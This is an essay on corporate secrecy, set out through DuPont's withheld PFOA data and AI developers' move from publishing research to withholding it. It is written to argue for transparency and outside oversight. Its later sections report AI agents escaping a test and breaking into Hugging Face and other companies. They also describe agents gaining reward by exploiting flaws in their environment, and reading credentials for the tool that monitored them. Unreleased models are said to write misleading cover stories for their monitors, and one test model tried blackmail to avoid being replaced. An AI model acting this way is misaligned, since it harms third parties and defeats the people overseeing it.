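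In a 2015 version of the paper, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi linked the change to globalisation and to companies' narrower scope. The narrower scope fits Nelson's argument that a company making fewer kinds of product is less likely to have a use for an unpredictable discovery from basic research. Spillovers to rivals and mergers are other explanations. Hounshell mentions that Chevron closed a major petroleum laboratory after buying Gulf, and that General Electric's purchase of RCA led to the closure of RCA's laboratory. He saw no uniform pattern, though, because some companies had increased their research spending since the end of the Cold War.

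An essay in Caixin (2019) expressed doubt that the rush to hire machine-learning experts would revive corporate science. It predicted quick gains from tasks such as improving auctions and advertising, and then companies would keep depending on universities for new ideas. That prediction was wrong for frontier AI, because developers do much of the field's research themselves.

So the secrecy of frontier developers is a different problem from the one that Arora and colleagues described. When a company closes its laboratory, society loses discoveries, but the company is not hiding findings about its products that outsiders need. A frontier developer that publishes less may still know as much as ever about how its models fail.

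### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont also kept a secret about safety. From 1951 it used PFOA, a chemical that 3M made and supplied, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia.

A federal law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, required chemical companies to report danger. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows that the agency is already adequately informed. In a memorandum on its case against DuPont, EPA (2013) sets out what the company had and when the agency received it:

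| Information | DuPont had it | EPA received it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies | 1981 | March 2001 | Lawyer for local residents |
| Tap water near the plant exceeded DuPont's own guideline | 1987 | March 2001 | Lawyer for local residents |
| Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | 1997 | December 2004 | DuPont, after EPA had begun its case |
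| High levels of PFOA in the blood of twelve residents | Summer 2004 | September 2004 | Lawyer for local residents |

The lawyer was Robert Bilott, who represented people near the plant in a class action over their drinking water. He obtained DuPont's documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to EPA. Until then, the agency's only evidence that PFOA reached the fetus came from laboratory animals.

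In May 1997, EPA requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the terms of the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 blood results. EPA couldn't have noticed the omission because it didn't know the results existed.

DuPont had little need of trade secret law here, because blood tests on pregnant workers would hardly have helped a rival make better Teflon. In the publishing rule, *R* was negative. DuPont later claimed the identities of the chemicals in the three rat studies as confidential business information, so EPA's public memorandum states that the studies contained evidence of substantial risk but does not name the chemicals.

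DuPont also chose its own water guideline of one part per billion, about 14 times the lifetime health advisory of 70 parts per trillion that EPA issued for PFOA in 2016. Even if the company had truthfully announced that the water met its guideline, residents would have learned little about whether it was safe to drink.

DuPont settled with EPA in December 2005. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million for all eight alleged violations and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA counted the 1981 results as missing for 7,204 days, nearly twenty years, and the maximum daily fines for those results alone came to $183.8 million. The penalty was less than 6% of that maximum, or about $1,400 a day over the same period.

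EPA had reasons to accept so much less. A judge might have ruled that the missing data did not directly disrupt the agency's work, which would have cut the maximum fine for that count to $6.1 million. A judge might instead have ruled that fines could reach back only five years, which would have cut it to $16.6 million. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar animal data and that the human results merely confirmed them. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reports that DuPont admitted no liability and that a company spokesperson said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently. The company, which has the most to lose from reporting, is the first to judge whether its information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that would require a report.

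The residents' lawsuit cost DuPont far more than the EPA's $16.5 million fine. The company set aside $108 million for the lawsuit and agreed to monitor residents' health, which could cost up to $235 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*.

Still, the duty to report had some effect once EPA enforced it. Reports from industry increased significantly after the agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in 2006 DuPont told EPA about 176 rat studies of other chemicals that it had never submitted, and that the agency judged that 57 of them revealed a possible substantial risk. The settlement also required DuPont to pay independent laboratories to test whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA, and the public could nominate members of a review panel for the work.

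### How far the comparison with AI goes

PFOA is the closest of these cases to a withheld safety finding about an AI model. In both, the company runs the tests, decides what counts as dangerous and can leave out a result without anyone noticing. But PFOA's harms built up over decades, which gave regulators and courts decades to respond. EPA waited almost twenty years for the 1981 results. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a lawsuit that reveals its test results could well end after the model is out of use. The results would then help to punish the developer or improve the next model, but they would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the old one.

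Bell's openness is a poor guide to what frontier developers will do voluntarily. They compete for customers, which makes *L* large, and no regulator guarantees them a return on their research as American regulators did for Bell. The industry is concentrated, so a government would have only a few companies to deal with. But the 1956 decree was easy to apply because it concerned patents, which were already public and numbered, so officials could list all 7,820 of them. Nobody outside a developer can list its trade secrets, and an order to hand them over might get the kind of answer that EPA got in 1997.

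People carry secrets with them when they change jobs. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to found his own company. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited such moves and Bell's liberal licensing with starting the growth of Silicon Valley. AI researchers also move between rival developers, so a training method may not stay secret for long. These moves help outside checkers much less, because what a researcher tells a new employer about an old employer's failed safety test is still hidden from the public. A confidentiality agreement may forbid even that conversation.

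People in Parkersburg could drink the water for years without learning what was in it, but anyone can question a public AI model and read its answers, for little money and without the developer's help. A researcher can catch a false claim about a released model's refusals in an afternoon. But the blood tests that Bilott sent to EPA in 2004 were useful because he had already learned from DuPont's own files which chemical mattered. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't know where a model failed the developer's tests may never ask it the right questions. Outsiders also can't question a version that the developer uses only internally, or see what the released model would do without its filter.

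## How did AI laboratories move from publishing to withholding?

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 staff, it described publishing at the top machine-learning conferences and giving away software tools. As a non-profit without a product, OpenAI had no sales to lose, so *L* in the publishing rule was close to zero.

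OpenAI was more guarded in the charter it adopted in 2018. It still published most of its AI research, but it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and was releasing a much smaller one instead. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had also withheld the training code and the full dataset. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them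 up. OpenAI's judgment that the model was too dangerous to release was itself a safety claim, and outsiders had no way to test it at that point.

OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the full model that November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) described the intervals as time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next, with help from outside research partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since called the fear "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though he credits it with leading the company to its policy of releasing models gradually and learning from each release.

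In March 2019, soon after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to attract investors, and by 2023 it was selling access to its models. The technical report for GPT-4, launched in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the training method and how the dataset was built. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it once did.

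OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked but kept the full version from outsiders. When it later released GPT-4, anyone could pay to use the model, but OpenAI would not explain how it had built it. This made a refusal rate easier to check in one way, because outsiders could put their own questions to GPT-4. But they couldn't find out whether the training data had included the questions in a published test, and OpenAI set no date for releasing the missing details. It planned instead to share them with third parties of its choosing, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

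The same report included a system card of about 60 pages on the model's risks, far more than OpenAI had written about the dangers of GPT-2 when announcing it. OpenAI had become more open about risks while disclosing less about its methods.

OpenAI still releases some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In August 2025 it released those of two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filter. OpenAI has not released the weights of its leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model in December 2026. In his April 2026 statement of principles, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why those principles change, but he did not promise to publish research.

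### Google makes papers wait

In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and nearly every language model since. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told his staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May 2023, citing two people who knew about the meeting.

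Google then merged its main AI research group with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had owned since 2014. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a tougher internal review that stopped some papers. Their sources were current and former researchers, one of whom said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work now. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

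The publishing rule implies that a company whose lead shrinks month by month will compromise with an embargo. A six-month embargo harms outsiders less than permanent secrecy would, but by the time a paper appears, the developer may have replaced the model it applies to.

Google was also late with a safety document. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a short system card). In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House a public report with every significant new model. Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a card because the release was experimental. A six-page card followed about three weeks later, but outside experts complained to TechCrunch that it had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. Google published a much longer technical report in June.

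The delay was only three weeks, and Google did publish the fuller report. Google's excuse matters more than the length of the delay, because people were already using the model and Google alone decided whether to call it experimental. OpenAI made a similar argument that April when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A company can more easily keep a voluntary promise to publish if it also decides which models the promise covers.

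### Meta and Anthropic

Meta kept releasing its model weights longer than the other large American companies. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open weights, explaining that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models. This is Teece's argument applied to AI. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it introduced in October 2026, are closed.

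Meta cited safety as its reason, but its commercial position was also changing. It had spent heavily on recruiting researchers and building data centres, and releasing the weights would have given competitors the result for free. We can't tell from Zuckerberg's public statements how much each reason mattered, since both favoured withholding the weights.

Anthropic, which had made no founding promise of openness, said in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress across the field. It did plan to publish safety research. By November 2026 it was applying similar reasoning to evidence about risk. According to the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic redacted material from a METR report on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

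### Are companies publishing fewer papers?

These decisions show what companies intended, or what they were willing to say about it. Paper counts might show how much the companies' behaviour changed, but they are hard to interpret.

Coakley and colleagues also recorded whether each paper in their study of five AI conferences had at least one author from industry. The industry share of empirical papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably, though in 2024 it was still higher than in 2014. Coakley and colleagues describe this as a fall in the number of industry papers, but they plot only the share. The conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if their share had dropped by about 45% or more. If the drop was smaller, companies published more papers, but everyone else's output grew faster.

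Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar peak with a different measure. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for company funding. The share reporting it rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, where their data ends. This undercounts company involvement, because a company's own employees may not acknowledge it as a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that big companies may be moving from conferences to their own channels, where OpenAI already published most of its work.

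Both peaks came before Google and OpenAI changed their policies in early 2023, so those changes can't have started the decline. They could have deepened it later, but checking that requires more recent data.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors gets half a paper. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which fits the reports about its publication rules. But it also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial chatbot to protect. Part of the decline may therefore have a shared cause, such as a database that is slow to add recent papers.

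Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation for why Google DeepMind published fewer papers, which is that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini product. Researchers who spend their time on a product write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing. Meta's total, equivalent to 64 papers over the whole period, is almost certainly too low because the search did not cover its website. The study also left out system cards, which companies were expanding, so it did not measure that growth.

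The papers that companies do publish have become better documented. Coakley and colleagues compared industry papers with purely academic ones on seven kinds of documentation, for each conference and year. Academic papers were usually better documented until 2017, but industry papers usually have been since 2018. Over the whole period, industry led in 200 comparisons and academia in 177, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

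In 2024, academic papers at all five conferences were more likely than industry papers to share code, which a company would be most reluctant to hand to a rival. Industry papers did better on details such as how they had split their data.

Documentation can also improve on average without any company becoming more open. Suppose a company publishes 50 academic papers a year, 40 of which share code, and 50 product-related papers, 10 of which do. Overall, half of its papers share code. If it stops publishing 40 of the product-related papers, 42 of the remaining 60 share code. The rate rises to 70%, even though outsiders have lost 40 papers, including eight with code. Coakley and colleagues suspect something like this is happening, since the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, or work whose code no longer gives the company a competitive advantage.

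### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A paper count gives a paper on a minor algorithm the same weight as one that explains how a company built its best model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, directly measures what companies disclose about their leading models. "Foundation model" is the index's term for a general-purpose model on which people can build many applications. A company scores one point for each of 100 items of information that it makes public in enough detail, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

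There have been three editions, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set out how the method changed between them:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | How the index gathered and scored information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers collected what was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 items, but companies submitted reports and could disclose new information in them |
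| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised items and stricter standards; seven companies submitted reports and the researchers compiled the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items in response to the index's requests. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been roughly 41, only a little above the first edition's. The new information was still useful to readers, but it shows how companies respond to a request more than how open they are without being asked.

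The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Some items were new and the standard for others was higher, so a company could lose points without hiding anything it had previously disclosed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also joined the index, with scores between 14 and 32, while several of the most open developers from 2024 dropped out. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, compared with 17 for the whole index, because large gains at IBM and the business-software company Writer offset much of the loss elsewhere.

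Six companies appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The average transparency score for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rose from about 45 in 2023 to 52, then fell to 38 in 2025. Without Meta, it rose from 41 to 49 and returned to 41, so Meta accounts for nearly all of the net fall. Meta had the highest score of any company in the first edition, though Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted that even the leading scores, from 47 to 54, were unimpressive. By 2025 Meta ranked last of the six companies, even though anyone could download the weights of Llama 4, the model it was scored on. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency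 of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Llama 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 as the models covered by the 2025 edition, so its scores don't apply to Muse or any other leading model of late 2026.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was one of two companies that had written their own report in 2024 but left the first draft to the researchers in 2025. This may have lowered its score, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

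Some of the findings don't depend on comparing averages. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. OpenAI's decision to leave these details out of the GPT-4 report was news in 2023, but less than three years later such omissions were ordinary practice.

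Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish the results of capability and risk tests but say little about the methods, often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because the answers were in its training data.

### What companies publish more of

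System cards have grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 (March 2024) was about 40 pages long, and its card for Claude 4 (May 2025) was about 120. The longer card included unflattering results that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out, such as a test scenario in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But a longer card does not make the tests repeatable, and Anthropic's score of 46 in the 2025 index was for Claude 4, the model with the longer card.

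Companies have also published details of some safeguards. Strauss and colleagues undercount this work, finding only four papers on moderation and filtering among the thousands they collected, two of which, judging by their titles, were about screening adverts on Google. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic published a paper on filters it calls "constitutional classifiers", explaining how it trained them and reporting that they cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic evidently thought it could describe the general method without helping attackers or rivals too much.

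Rival developers sometimes do safety research together. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published failings it found in the other's. In December 2026 researchers from both companies joined Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to publish *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread through a model during training. This work suggests that companies have not simply stopped publishing. It fits the idea that a developer gains from having safer rivals (this gain is *B* in the publishing rule).

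Open weights are the largest exception to the trend toward withholding. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and trail the leading closed models by some months. The Next Web reported that Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI. An outsider who has the weights can test the model's refusals without its filter, as often as they like, on a version the developer can't change.

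But the weights don't reveal how the developer made them. DeepSeek has published more about its methods than most of its American competitors, and in September 2025 *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, with extra safety information that reviewers had requested. The 2025 index still gave DeepSeek 32 points for R1. Alibaba, which also releases weights, got 26. Both lost points on things like training data and how people use the models, which nobody can learn from the weights alone.

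### Smaller or more selective?

The evidence for a general fall in publishing is weak. The conference studies measure shares of papers rather than totals, the decline at Google DeepMind coincides with declines at universities, and much of the drop in the transparency index comes from changes in its method and in which companies it covers. Google DeepMind is the laboratory most likely to have actually published fewer papers, because its paper count and its staff's accounts agree, but no comparable record exists for the other laboratories.

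The evidence that companies became selective is much better. The GPT-4 report, the Google rules and the Muse models are all cases of companies withholding information that would help a competitor build a similar product, and the empty scores for basic model information show how common this had become by 2025. Over the same years, the companies wrote more about risk. OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted roughly this change, but gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less. Companies have since cited competition as well.

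Companies now publish far more of what they think about their own models than they did in 2019, but the material they select is more useful for learning their opinions than for checking them. A 120-page card can contain hundreds of results, each with the same gaps as the hypothetical 99% refusal rate.

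## Which safety findings are now withheld?

Nobody outside a company can list the findings it has kept to itself. Outsiders learn that such findings exist from redaction notices, former employees, leaks, lawsuits and later admissions by the company. Some of these sources provide much better evidence than others.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and according to the assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is strong evidence that something important is missing, because METR had seen the material and Anthropic gave its reason for removing it. A company can also leave evidence out of a document from the start, so that there is nothing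 to redact. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey.

Former employees can speak under their own names about what they saw, but each saw only part of the company, and some have grievances or confidentiality agreements. Leaks are weaker evidence because readers can't judge an unnamed source. Two dozen sources are better than one, unless they all rely on the same person's account. Lawsuit documents, such as DuPont's blood tests, are hard to dispute but tend to come out years late. A company's admission is good evidence of what it concedes, but the company may not have conceded everything.

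All of these traces are more likely to reveal dramatic cases than routine ones. An employee may resign over a blocked paper, and a victim may report a break-in, but hardly anyone leaks that one training method worked slightly better than the others. Outsiders therefore know least about routine findings, which may be most of what companies withhold.

### How models learn to behave well

Developers test whether their models deceive people, cheat on tasks or resist correction. A model can pass such a test because training made it honest, or because training taught it what the test rewards. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it is hard to tell which has happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she adds that researchers at AI companies study their competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how others train and monitor models, but that these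 documents usually lack the detail to be much help. If these experts, who have their own models to experiment on, can't reproduce a method from its description, an outsider is unlikely to be able to check it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 200 test situations, so the developer reports a rate of 2%. If training included close variants of 150 of those situations and all four failures were among the other 50, the rate in unfamiliar situations is 8%. Only someone who can compare the test with the training material would know to calculate this second rate. That material includes the simulated tasks used to train the model, which companies are especially reluctant to show rivals because the tasks also make the model more capable.

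One finding of this kind came out in August 2026, in OpenAI's technical report on how its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into another company. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success. Anyone assessing a claim that OpenAI trains its models to respect limits would want to know this, but OpenAI published it only in a report on a break-in that was already public.

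### Unreleased models

A system card describes a model that the public can use, or soon will. Companies also use models for their own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) used a chart from METR's assessment to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Including the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public Fable model raised the average to 5.4.

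A biologist can't tell from a five-point difference on a composite index whether the internal model is better at designing a virus. The estimate probably also understates the newest models' lead, because METR dated each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and a small group may have used it earlier.

Leaving out the internal models can change the conclusion about how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once they are charted alongside the public models, a reader can no longer argue that Anthropic's models made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Including the latest of them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

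Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a private and a public version, which differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate but left out the company's uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning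 threshold.

Outsiders know even less about how unreleased models behave. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

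In their quoted replies, the companies did not dispute this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Some public evidence supports the claim about the models' abilities, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The claim about control is harder to use without knowing how often the models escape in tests. An escape rate of one in ten and a rate of one in ten thousand could both worry the people who work on the models, but they call for different precautions.

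### Weaknesses in a company's own models, or a rival's

Nicholas Carlini finds ways to attack machine-learning systems so that others can defend them. In March 2025 he left Google DeepMind after seven years at Google. He explained why in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), writing that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should contain neither publicity nor legalistic hedging. He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had been able to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules.

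Carlini gave the details to his colleagues but not to the public, because he saw no compelling public interest in them. We therefore don't know which papers DeepMind delayed, or whether its reviewers had good reasons. He was also leaving for Anthropic, a competitor that he expected to publish its safety research. He admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances that other people might not get, and he advised against trusting any company completely. Still, he put his name to a complaint about an employer whose cooperation he might need again, and he had published papers, so he had no lack of output to excuse. His account also shows why a list of publications is a poor test of openness, since his own looked healthy to outsiders.

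A month later the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's stricter publication rules, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. If a company compares its model with a rival's on ten safety tests and publishes only the five it wins, readers will think it wins every time.

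One current DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like hostile tit-for-tat, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

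DeepMind had published such work before. In November 2023, Carlini and other researchers there described a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days' notice. That paper supports DeepMind's reply, but Carlini may have had to fight to publish it, and it appeared more than a year before the Financial Times story. The conflicting accounts of one unnamed employee and one unnamed defender don't settle what happened to the blocked paper. If the employee is right, the motive was unusual, because a company would normally be glad to publicise a rival's flaws. If two companies each held back findings about the other, both would look safer than they are, even without an agreement.

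Former OpenAI employees differ on how freely the company publishes its research. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that much of its safety work goes unpublished. He was partly defending OpenAI, because he thought outsiders underestimated how much of this work it did. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024, though he thought some constraints were reasonable in a company. Another former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without also offering a solution. But another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. These employees worked on different subjects in different years, so all of them may be right.

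### Safeguards inside the company

A company may switch off a public product's safeguards when it runs the same model itself. OpenAI has admitted that it deliberately left safeguards off for the test that led to the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says it also tested Claude without the monitoring and filters of the public versions, and that Claude hacked three companies during those tests. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions, along with a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually been using the model.

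Turning off a filter for a hacking test makes sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But something else then has to contain the model. Outsiders don't know how often companies also run models without safeguards for ordinary work, or how much misbehaviour internal monitoring misses. If a company reports catching nine incidents in a year, outsiders can't tell whether there were ten in total or 900.

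OpenAI's August report is a rare account of monitoring that failed. A tool raised an alert in June, but monitoring did not flag the agents' actions when they broke into Hugging Face. The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool, which gave them the means to try to interfere with it. A developer that relies on monitoring to show that a model is safe to use internally assumes that the model can't interfere with the monitor.

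### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

The break-in happened in July 2026. The public learned about it in stages, and the first disclosure came from the victim:

| Made public in 2026 | By whom | What people learned |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The attackers were its own models, which had escaped a test |
| 28–29 July | News reports | The agents had also breached a customer of a second company, Modal Labs |
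| 6 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had been communicating through an improvised message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI, in its technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June, and the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems |
| 26 August | Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor | An outside account of the agents' behaviour and reasoning |

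OpenAI identified its models quickly, but took another 36 days to publish what its staff had noticed beforehand. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, considers this timeline the interesting part of the report. For about three months, outsiders judging whether OpenAI could contain its models did not know that it had already failed to do so, which was the most relevant evidence.

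Part of the delay after the attack has an innocent explanation, because investigators had to work out what many agents had done across several companies. That doesn't explain the silence in June. Staff thought the alert too minor to stop a test, so they are unlikely to have thought it worth announcing. It may have stayed private because nobody recognised it as a safety finding.

The two accounts of 26 August differ in what they let readers check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's account quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quoted the models. Cotra, one of its three contributors, says they published their methodology but not the prompts or code they used for the analysis.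 More may come out through the courts, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

Other developers then disclosed break-ins. Anthropic reported three at the end of July. On 18 September, Google announced that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to the list of incidents in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). Google may have discovered the intrusions only when it reviewed old tests, in which case it had nothing to withhold for most of those four months. But that would mean a model could break into three companies without its developer noticing, and Google could have honestly said in June that it knew of no such incidents even though they had already happened.

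### Computing power for safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever have. If a company with 100 machines promises 20 of them to safety and then grows to 1,000 machines, those 20 are 2% of the total.

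In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and the company dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported from unnamed sources that the team had never received the amount OpenAI promised. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it owned or how much the team used, so outsiders could not check whether the company had broken its promise.

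Figures for other companies are no better. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) says that 6% of Anthropic's research computing goes to safety, but gives no source. Even a figure from the company would need a definition of what counts as safety. If a developer uses 5% of its computing to study deception and 15% to train on human feedback, which makes models both safer and more useful, it could truthfully report its safety share as 5% or 20%.

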